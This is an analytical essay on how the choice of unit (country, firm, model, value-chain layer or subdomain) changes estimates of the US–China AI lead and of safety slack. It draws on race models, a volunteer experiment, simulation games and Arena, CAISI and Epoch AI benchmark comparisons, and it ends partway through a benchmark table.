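# How the Unit of Analysis Changes Conclusions About the AI Race

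## What is being compared when someone speaks of an AI race

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence, or to gain control of it, before a rival does. People use the phrase for several contests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race between the United States and China. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mathematically models a race between firms, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) covers firms, laboratories and states. People also compare things that cannot race, such as two chatbots or the power stations of two countries.

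Alina Polyakova wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026 that the answer to "who is ahead?" depends on what one measures: the United States leads in capability and capital, China in cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine in battlefield use. Even the distance between the United States and China is in dispute. In spring 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government body that evaluates AI models, put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier (the highest capability of any model at that date), while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that the gap had almost completely closed. These answers differ partly because of disagreement about facts and partly because of the unit of analysis, meaning the kind of thing the speaker compares.

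### Five units

The most familiar unit is the country. In a Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, Haag (2025) estimates that about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power is in the United States and 14 percent is in China.

A firm is a smaller unit than a country, and the order of firms can change while the order of countries stays the same. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI held the top score in April 2026, and Anthropic, also an American firm, took the top place in June.

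A single model is an even smaller unit of analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, came out one day apart in April 2026, and Epoch AI scores them at 158.7 and 149.2.

Another unit of comparison is the layer of the value chain, meaning a stage in producing or using AI: minerals, energy, chips, cloud, models, or devices. The ranking of the two countries reverses at the energy layer, where Haag gives China roughly 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States 1,293.

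The last unit is the subdomain, a single area of ability or use. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was ahead of every other model at designing web pages but behind a seven-month-old American model in very hard mathematics.

Unlike the other units, layers such as energy and subdomains such as mathematics are areas in which countries and firms compete, not competitors themselves. A claim about a layer or subdomain therefore needs a second unit to be complete. For example, "China is ahead in mathematics" could refer to China's best model, its best firm or its mathematicians.

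Two comparisons can use the same unit but different indicators, the measurable quantities that stand in for AI capability. Haag lists China second on Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and thirtieth on the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. Both indices use the country as the unit, but they combine different components with different weights and cover different years.

Political scientists had a version of this problem long before AI. Singer (1961), in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, complained that his colleagues wandered between the whole international system, nations, pressure groups and individuals as the needs of the moment required. He called the habit "vertical drift". He compared the choice of level to the choice of a map projection, where one kind of map distorts the far north and another distorts the equator, and each is still good for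 something. An observer of the whole system tends to see nations as identical billiard balls. An observer of single nations tends to exaggerate their differences, and to credit the virtues to his own side. Singer did not declare either level the better one. His rule was that "we cannot afford to shift our orientation in the midst of a study", because findings from two levels do not add up until someone translates one into the terms of the other. (A later article, *Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis* (2007), separates the two words: the level is a matter of how to study, the unit a matter of what to study.)

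People often argue that because America is some months ahead of China, the leading American laboratory has time to spend some months on safety. This argument shifts in the same way, from a premise about a country to a conclusion about a firm.

### Lead, racing pressure and safety slack

A lead is the gap between first and second place, measured in scores or time. Anyone can calculate the gap between two models' scores, but only someone who makes decisions can use it. A company such as OpenAI can choose to wait for a rival, as can a government with legal power over the firms on its territory, but a model such as GPT-5.5 cannot. If no official in Washington can hold back several companies at once, then nobody can use "America's lead", even if it is calculated correctly.

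Racing pressure is the incentive to move faster because a rival might get ahead. It also requires a decision-maker, and it depends on what that decision-maker believes. Singer pointed out that institutions, unlike people, have images and expectations only in a metaphorical sense. In an AI race, beliefs about rivals can easily be out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, assumes a delay before rivals can observe what a firm has internally.

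*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether participants in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development based on the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Its main finding was that falling behind drives the unsafe choices. The participants were individuals playing a game, so applying this finding to a cabinet or a board of directors changes the unit of analysis.

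*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest with rivals from two other sources of hurry: discounting (caring less about costs that come later) and the hazard externality (the harm from a disaster that falls on others). A firm with no rival could still rush because of discounting.

Safety slack is the time or effort an actor can put into safety without losing its place in the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains why companies may have little of it. When one company cuts its testing to release sooner, the others feel pressure to do the same, and all of them end up with less safety than they would prefer, in roughly the same order as before. The same reasoning suggests that the order would also stay roughly the same if they all added testing together. So a group that can act together has more slack than any of its members alone. A government can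 in principle use regulation to make the firms in its country act together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that this is much harder beyond the borders of a sovereign state, where a race between countries takes place.

### Four firms and three leads

Suppose there are three American firms, A, B and C, whose best models score 100, 99 and 90, and one Chinese firm, D, whose best model scores 93.

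| Comparison | Calculation | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Best US firm and best Chinese firm | 100 − 93 | 7 |
| Average US firm and the Chinese firm | 96.3 − 93 | about 3 |
| Top firm and its nearest rival | 100 − 99 | 1 |

All three figures are right, but they support different conclusions about slack. A's own slack is less than one point. If A pauses long enough to give up two points, it loses first place to B, another American firm, long before D catches up. A government that could hold back all three American firms together would have up to seven points of slack.

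The difference between 7 and 3 comes from aggregation, the rule for turning several members into one figure for the group. Comparing each country's best firm tracks the frontier but ignores every other firm, while comparing averages makes the result depend on which firms are listed. If a fourth American firm with a score of 80 were added, the American average would drop to 92.25 and the United States would trail China by 0.75, even though no American firm had got worse. Totals make sense for chips or electricity but not for scores, because several mediocre models are not equivalent to one excellent model. For quantities that can be totalled, the choice between a total and a figure per head still matters. By Haag's figures, the United States has about 33 million installed servers and China about 21 million, a ratio of 1.6. Per thousand people, the figures are roughly 100 and 15 (for a Chinese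 population of about 1.4 billion), a ratio of nearly 7.

The invented numbers resemble real ones. In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's best model had 162.5, OpenAI's 161.7, Meta's 155.2, and the Chinese firm Moonshot's 157.3. The best American model led the best Chinese model by 5.2 points, and the three American firms averaged 2.5 points above Moonshot. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points, well inside the margin of error, and Meta scored below Moonshot.

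A five-point US lead over China does not imply that Meta is ahead of Moonshot. Social scientists call inferring facts about members from facts about their group the ecological fallacy. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* gives the classic example, using the 1930 US census. Across the country's nine large regions, the share of foreign-born residents and the share of illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.62, so regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Across individuals, the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate. The signs differ because immigrants had settled in regions where the native-born population was more literate.

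Robinson also showed that the size of the groups matters. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 for individuals, 0.77 for states and 0.95 for the nine regions. His algebraic explanation was that a regional percentage uses only the totals for each region (how many immigrants, how many illiterates), and many different populations of individuals fit the same totals. Similarly, a reader cannot work out any one firm's position from national AI figures. The reverse inference also fails, since one excellent Chinese model does not show that Chinese firms in general are close behind.

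### Where to count a firm or a chip

Attribution is the rule that assigns a model, chip, paper or person to a country or firm. It can affect which country is in second place. Suppose firm B has its headquarters in London. The best American firm still leads the best Chinese one by 7, but the United Kingdom is now in second place, and the American lead over it is 1.

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out in November 2025. Epoch AI's statement that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States therefore depends on counting Gemini 3 Pro as American. Counting it as only British would have put the United Kingdom in the lead for a few weeks.

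Chips are harder still to assign to a country. A chip that an American company designs, a Taiwanese factory makes and a Chinese firm rents in a Malaysian data centre could count for any of the four countries, depending on whether one looks at design, manufacture, use or location. The records are also incomplete. The supercomputers behind Haag's 74 percent make up only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and smuggled chips may make the Chinese share look too low. But Haag also cites local reports from March 2025 that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources stood idle, so a count of installed machines could overstate what Chinese firms use.

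### Points, percentages and months

The same gap can also look large or small depending on the scale. Epoch AI set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but it could have picked other numbers. Scores on this scale can therefore be compared by their differences but not by percentages. In the four-firm example, 100 is 7.5 percent more than 93. Subtracting 80 from every score changes nothing about the firms, but it turns those two scores into 20 and 13, a gap of 54 percent.

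The meaning of a point also differs between scales. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it 75 percent of the time. If the weaker model already succeeds 90 percent of the time, the same 200 points add only about 6 percentage points, and the two models would look nearly equal on that benchmark. For the ECI, Epoch AI gives a rough conversion from the time of the index's launch, when 5 points went with a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, a 7-point gap means tasks about 2.6 times as long, which sounds much larger than a gap of 7.5 percent.

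Months are the most natural scale for questions about safety, and there are at least three ways to convert a lead into months. The easiest is to divide the gap in scores by the rate at which scores are rising. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out. If the four firms' scores were ECI points, A's lead over B would be 26 days and its lead over D six months. The result depends on the rate used. Models without this training had improved at 6 points a year, and at that rate A's seven-point lead over D would be fourteen months.

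The other two ways of measuring the gap use the dates of actual models. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). Epoch AI's own comparison of the United States and China uses the backward-looking gap and treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

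Enough time has passed since April 2025 to try all three on Epoch AI's later scores. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and it scored 147.1. The best Chinese model at the time, DeepSeek-R1, scored 139.7, which was 7.3 points lower.

- Dividing by the trend gives about six months.
- Looking back gives four, since the American frontier had passed DeepSeek-R1's level in mid-December 2024.
- Waiting gives nine, because no Chinese model scored higher than o3 until Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026. If a score within one point is good enough, Kimi K2 Thinking had drawn level in early November, after a little under seven months.

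These measures disagree partly because scores jump when new models are released, so the result depends heavily on which release is nearest. They also track different things, since looking back measures how fast the leader used to improve, while waiting measures how fast the follower improves afterwards. The disagreement is not limited to April 2025. Epoch AI estimated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have been an average of 8 points and four months behind closed ones. Dividing those 8 points by the trend would give nearly seven months.

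The waiting time is the relevant measure of safety slack because it is how long a leader could have stood still before a rival caught up. Unlike the other measures, it can't be known at the time. Even in hindsight, it is accurate only if the rival would have moved at the same speed while the leader stood still, which is doubtful if the rival was learning from the leader's models.

A lead also has to be measured against the right rival. Google DeepMind was the first competitor of any nationality to outscore o3, with Gemini 3 Pro after seven months. Grok 4, from the American firm xAI, had come within a point of o3 in less than three months. By these scores, the United States could have stopped improving in April 2025 for between seven and nine months before a foreign rival caught up, and OpenAI for between three and seven months before any competitor did.

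## A race model solved for countries and then for firms

How much safety work the leader can do without being overtaken depends on its lead in months, what its rivals would do to catch up, and how much they mind losing. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race includes the last two factors. Its players are "teams", so a reader can solve the same equations once with countries as the teams and once with firms.

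### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

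A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's win. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone's capability is public and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has two options:

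- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, and the second team expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. For that it needs a safety level just below s − Δ, and since it would then be the one running the risk, it expects just under s − Δ.

Staying behind is at least as good when s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's own expected payoff is s, so it chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to take the lead. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. It describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own choice.

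The formula uses the runner-up's enmity because the leader limits its precautions according to how far the runner-up would go to stop it. How much the leader would hate to lose doesn't matter, because the leader wins anyway.

### A seven-month lead and a one-month lead

To use the formula with leads measured in months, we have to decide how many months a unit of capability is worth. Going from total safety to none raises a team's score by exactly 1, so a unit is the head start a team gains by dropping all its precautions. The following illustration assumes that this head start is 12 months. It uses a 7-month lead for a country, close to CAISI's estimate of eight months for the American lead over China, and a 1-month lead for a firm, which has been about the gap between the top American firms.

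| Players | Lead | Runner-up's enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 7 months | 1 | 0.58 | 42% |
| Two firms | 1 month | 1 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Two firms | 1 month | 0.5 | 0.17 | 83% |

The last row halves the enmity between firms, since a firm may mind losing to a domestic competitor less than a government minds losing to a foreign power. This doubles the leading firm's safety, but it is still less than a third of the leading country's. The firms' enmity would have to fall to one seventh, about 0.14, before their leader could be as careful as the leading country.

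These chances of disaster shouldn't be read as forecasts, since they depend heavily on the assumption that dropping all precautions gains a team 12 months. If it gained only 3 months, the leading country could maintain total safety, while the leading firm's safety level would be 0.33 with an enmity of 1. If it gained 24 months, the safety levels would be 0.29 for the country and 0.04 for the firm. The ratio between the two levels stays at seven to one however many months are gained, provided neither leader reaches total safety and the enmities are equal.

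The formula also gives safety slack in months. At an enmity of 1, the leading country spends exactly its 7-month lead on precautions. The leading firm, at an enmity of 0.5, can spend 2 months, twice its 1-month lead, because a runner-up that would be fairly content with the leader's success still takes some precautions of its own.

A leading American firm has both kinds of rival at once. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they mention differing enmities as a possible refinement. In that case, the runner-up's calculation applies to each rival separately, and the lowest resulting limit caps the leader's safety. If a firm has a domestic rival one month behind (enmity 0.5) and a Chinese rival seven months behind (enmity 1), the domestic rival limits its safety to 0.17 and the Chinese rival to 0.58, so the firm's limit is 0.17. The distance to China would begin to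 matter only if the domestic rival's enmity fell below one seventh, or if the two American firms were made to act as one. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce their number.

A government could also change the size of the lead. In the 2023 model *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a government-like body sets the price each firm pays for computing power. A large enough subsidy to a single firm can make safety as high as one likes, because that firm can then be careful and still win. The logic is the same as increasing Δ in Δ/e.

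### More teams and more information

Choosing a unit also changes the number of players. The same world can be described as a race between two countries or among five firms, and in the model the number of players matters even before anyone's lead is known.

When no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level, s. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The same cut adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so every extra team lowers safety. When capabilities are public, extra teams matter because they narrow the expected gap between first and second place. That gap is µ/(n + 1), or a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five.

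The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability matters a fair amount (µ = 2).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if that capability is low, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

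The table also contains the paper's most surprising result, that information makes the race more dangerous. Ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge. Public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge at an enmity of 1, but it can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race between states and view public information more favourably. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Overall this is less risky than private information, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage nearly settles who wins. The two results are compatible, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the highest score always wins, which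 is as decisive as a race can be. How decisive a real race is remains open, and it could easily differ between firms and states, since a firm that comes second may still sell its product, while a state may fear that second place is permanent.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of catastrophe once it arrives is higher. The industry's total resources stay the same, so comparing only countries' total computing power would show no difference.

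Beyond a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. In an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so while the others are racing, it might as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at this critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, because each firm has room to spend on safety too.

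An earlier model by one of the same economists has the opposite result for the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold, beyond which the survival of all of them is at risk. Having two competitors instead of one creates the danger, but adding more reduces recklessness, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. Whether more firms mean more danger therefore depends on how the danger arises. They do if firms draw on a common pool that could have paid for safety, but may not if all firms are approaching the same threshold.

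*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition may lead firms to deploy too early to be first, but may also lead them to hold back and learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### What rivals can see

Of the models so far, only that of Choi and colleagues has players react to one another over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at full speed until they decide to stop for good. A footnote adds that the model may also apply to states. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. A firm weighs the percentage by which further development would raise its profits against the risk of losing everything. If another month would add 3 percent to profits and carry a 2 percent risk, it continues.

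When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make the outcome worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops first.

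In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate g, slower than capability can grow, and danger arises when the best model's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing (growing capability only as fast as safety knowledge) is. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, so two firms may race even though both would prefer to pace.

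Pacing is harder to sustain in a version of the race model where rivals see a firm's internal models only after a delay, because a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. With safety knowledge growing at half of full speed, six hidden months would give the cheater a lead worth three months of full-speed work. That is three times the lead between firms in the worked example, so a one-month gap between released models is weak evidence of which firm has the more advanced internal models. In the middle range of danger, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. At high danger, it can hold with any delay, although joint racing also remains possible in this version. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could shorten the delay.

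Information has a different effect in these results than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where it is dangerous. Teams in that model choose their level of safety only once, so seeing a close rival only gives them a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, a firm that sees a rival hold back has a reason to do the same, and the prospect of being seen discourages cheating.

A leader can also use its lead to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, where the players are great powers, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of coming first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

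### How much of the hurry comes from rivals

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies these effects for three competing laboratories. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same pace for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent.

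The paper then removes the causes of the hurry one at a time. Removing the contest for first place closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk if it is done before removing the harm to others (the hazard externality), and less if it is done after. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, and the average is 44 percent. Rivalry therefore explains roughly half of the extra risk, though the exact share is quite uncertain.

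Part of that share follows from how Gan, the economist who wrote the paper, set up the calculation. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. At that speed, an extra month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Discounting and the externality could explain why a lab ignores a benefit of only 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the rest. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs put the assumed half into research.

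The model is clearer about who has to act. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect competitors to slow down, but they predict a stronger response if the single firm can commit itself convincingly. Forcing every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only from 75 to about 54 percent. A rule on speed that binds all three labs lowers it much further, though a foreign lab outside the rule would restart the contest.

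### Volunteers in a two-player race

None of these models shows how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment designed to find out. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited volunteers online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each volunteer played a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

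Unsafe choices carried a risk for the winner only. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost all earnings from the race with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61, 27 or 7 points each in the three groups. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, and could expect about 99 points even in the 90 percent group. In the two riskier groups, then, both players did better if both were careful, but each had an incentive to be slightly less careful than the other.

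The volunteers chose Unsafe in 64 percent of rounds in the 10 percent group and in 56 percent of rounds in each of the 60 and 90 percent groups. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The 60 and 90 percent groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful at 90 percent. People's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict what they did.

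The title's claim about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis done after these predictions had failed. The clearest pattern in that analysis is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just chosen it. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

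The evidence on race position is much weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, being one step behind instead of level was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to 57 percent. This was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each person's first choice (p = 0.11). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated association was reversed. A simpler analysis that didn't separate these cases found, if anything, slightly more Unsafe play among those ahead. That is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe is also how people got ahead, and the researchers say the figures are associations, not effects.

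### From pairs of people to firms and countries

The instructions described the volunteers as companies, so the experiment is closer to a race between firms than to one between states. It also fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues well in one respect, because a volunteer who lost the race got the same few points whether the winner succeeded or suffered a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of about 1.

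The experiment fits the model worst in its treatment of danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster hurts everyone, but in the experiment it hurt only the winner, so nobody had to fear a rival's carelessness. Volunteers also saw their opponent's exact position after every round, whereas firms can hide their internal models. Every volunteer had a rival, so the study cannot show how much less risk people would take without one, and therefore does not measure racing pressure for firms or anyone else.

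Another gap is the number of players. If three firms are racing, the one in the middle is both ahead and behind, which never happens in a pair. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on language models that played the same kind of race, including versions with three to five players. How they reacted to their position depended on the model and its assigned persona, and did not change steadily with group size. Some models could repeat the rules without keeping track of the race, so these results are poor evidence about human firms, but they do count against assuming that results for pairs carry over to larger groups.

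The finding that people tend to respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves may transfer to firms and countries. Researchers have found similar tit-for-tat behaviour in many repeated games. In a board or a cabinet, though, several people have to agree, and they may be responding to a move their rival made months ago. Researchers could test this directly by having small committees play the race, telling some that their rival was a domestic company and others that it was a foreign state.

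### Firms and governments in the same game

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising* includes both. Some players act as the governments of the United States and China, and others run firms such as Google, Microsoft or Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

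The games usually began with a race between firms, which stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Firms then tended to form national blocs, with American firms siding with Washington and Chinese firms with Beijing. Cooperation usually came only when governments intervened, which more easily led to nationalisation in China and to public-private partnerships in the United States. Even then, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Players stole each other's models or algorithms in almost every game, and rival teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time.

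This evidence is fairly thin. It rests on the recollections of the three senior facilitators, collected in structured interviews, so words like "often" aren't based on counts. The designers also built the game around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it can't show how likely a race is. The game is more useful for showing that the players can change partway through, which a model with fixed players leaves out.

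In the worked example, a government that took control of the two American firms would replace a one-month lead with a seven-month one, and the safety level would rise from 0.17 to 0.58. But the runner-up would now be a state, which has options that the formula does not include. The runner-up in *Racing to the Precipice* can only cut its own precautions, whereas the losing bloc in the games often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A country that planned to spend all seven months on safety might therefore be attacked before the time was up.

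## Spring 2026: three measurements of the gap between the United States and China

The previous section's example assumed that the United States led China by 7 months. Measurements of the real lead available in spring 2026 differed widely. In April, Stanford HAI reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead. On 1 May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI had calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

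All three organisations compared the best models of the two countries, so they used the same unit of analysis. Their results differ mostly because they used different scales and compared different models.

### Votes between two answers

Stanford HAI took its figure from the Arena, a website where a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo scores, a kind of rating that comes from chess. Only the difference between two Elo scores has a meaning. If one model is d points above another, its expected share of the votes is

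1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points. The top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. For a 39-point difference, the formula predicts that users will prefer the American model's answer in about 56 out of 100 comparisons.

The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by 1,464. Like a percentage of ECI scores, it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 to every score would not change any predicted vote, but it would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent.

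The change in the gap over time is more informative than its current size. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, contrasted the 39-point gap with May 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a lead of over 300 points, GPT-4 would have won at least 85 percent of the votes against that model. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, a gap at which votes would split almost evenly. On this measure, Chinese models caught up a long way, mostly before 2026.

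Two models can differ greatly in ability even if one gets only 56 percent of the votes. Suppose both models answer 88 percent of requests equally well, so users split evenly on those, and the American model always wins on the other 12 percent. It would get 44 + 12 = 56 percent of the votes. If the 12 percent were the hardest requests, its Arena score would be almost the same as if it were slightly better at everything.

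Stanford HAI also reports doubts about the Arena. Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies able to swap model versions without a public record gain an advantage, and that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the Arena. A high rank may therefore partly reflect how well a model has been adapted to the Arena.

The same ratings, compared by firm, put OpenAI closer to ByteDance than to Anthropic. OpenAI's best model had 1,481 points, 22 fewer than Anthropic's and 17 more than ByteDance's. Stanford HAI's chart of selected firms leaves out ByteDance, so a reader who relied on it would take Alibaba's 1,449 as the best Chinese score and get a gap between the two countries of 54 points instead of 39.

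### Fourteen times the odds

CAISI gave models tasks with answers it could check. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, using a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. When students take different exams, their raw marks aren't comparable, because one exam may be harder. Item response theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question that only strong students answer correctly gets a high difficulty, and a student who answers such questions correctly gets a high ability.

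In CAISI's version, models take the place of students. Model i has a capability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. CAISI rescales capability so that 400 points multiply the odds by 10. The 460-point gap between the two models therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14.

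| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18. That range doesn't account for CAISI's choice of tests, which greatly affects the ratio.

Part of the difference from Stanford HAI's result comes from timing. GPT-5.5 came out in April, after the March Arena scores. CAISI also tested Claude Opus 4.6, the American model in Stanford HAI's comparison, and gave it 999 points, 199 more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gap corresponds to about 3 times the odds, instead of 14 times.

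### From a tie in mathematics to 39 points in hacking

CAISI's results on the nine benchmarks that DeepSeek V4 Pro took are very uneven.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
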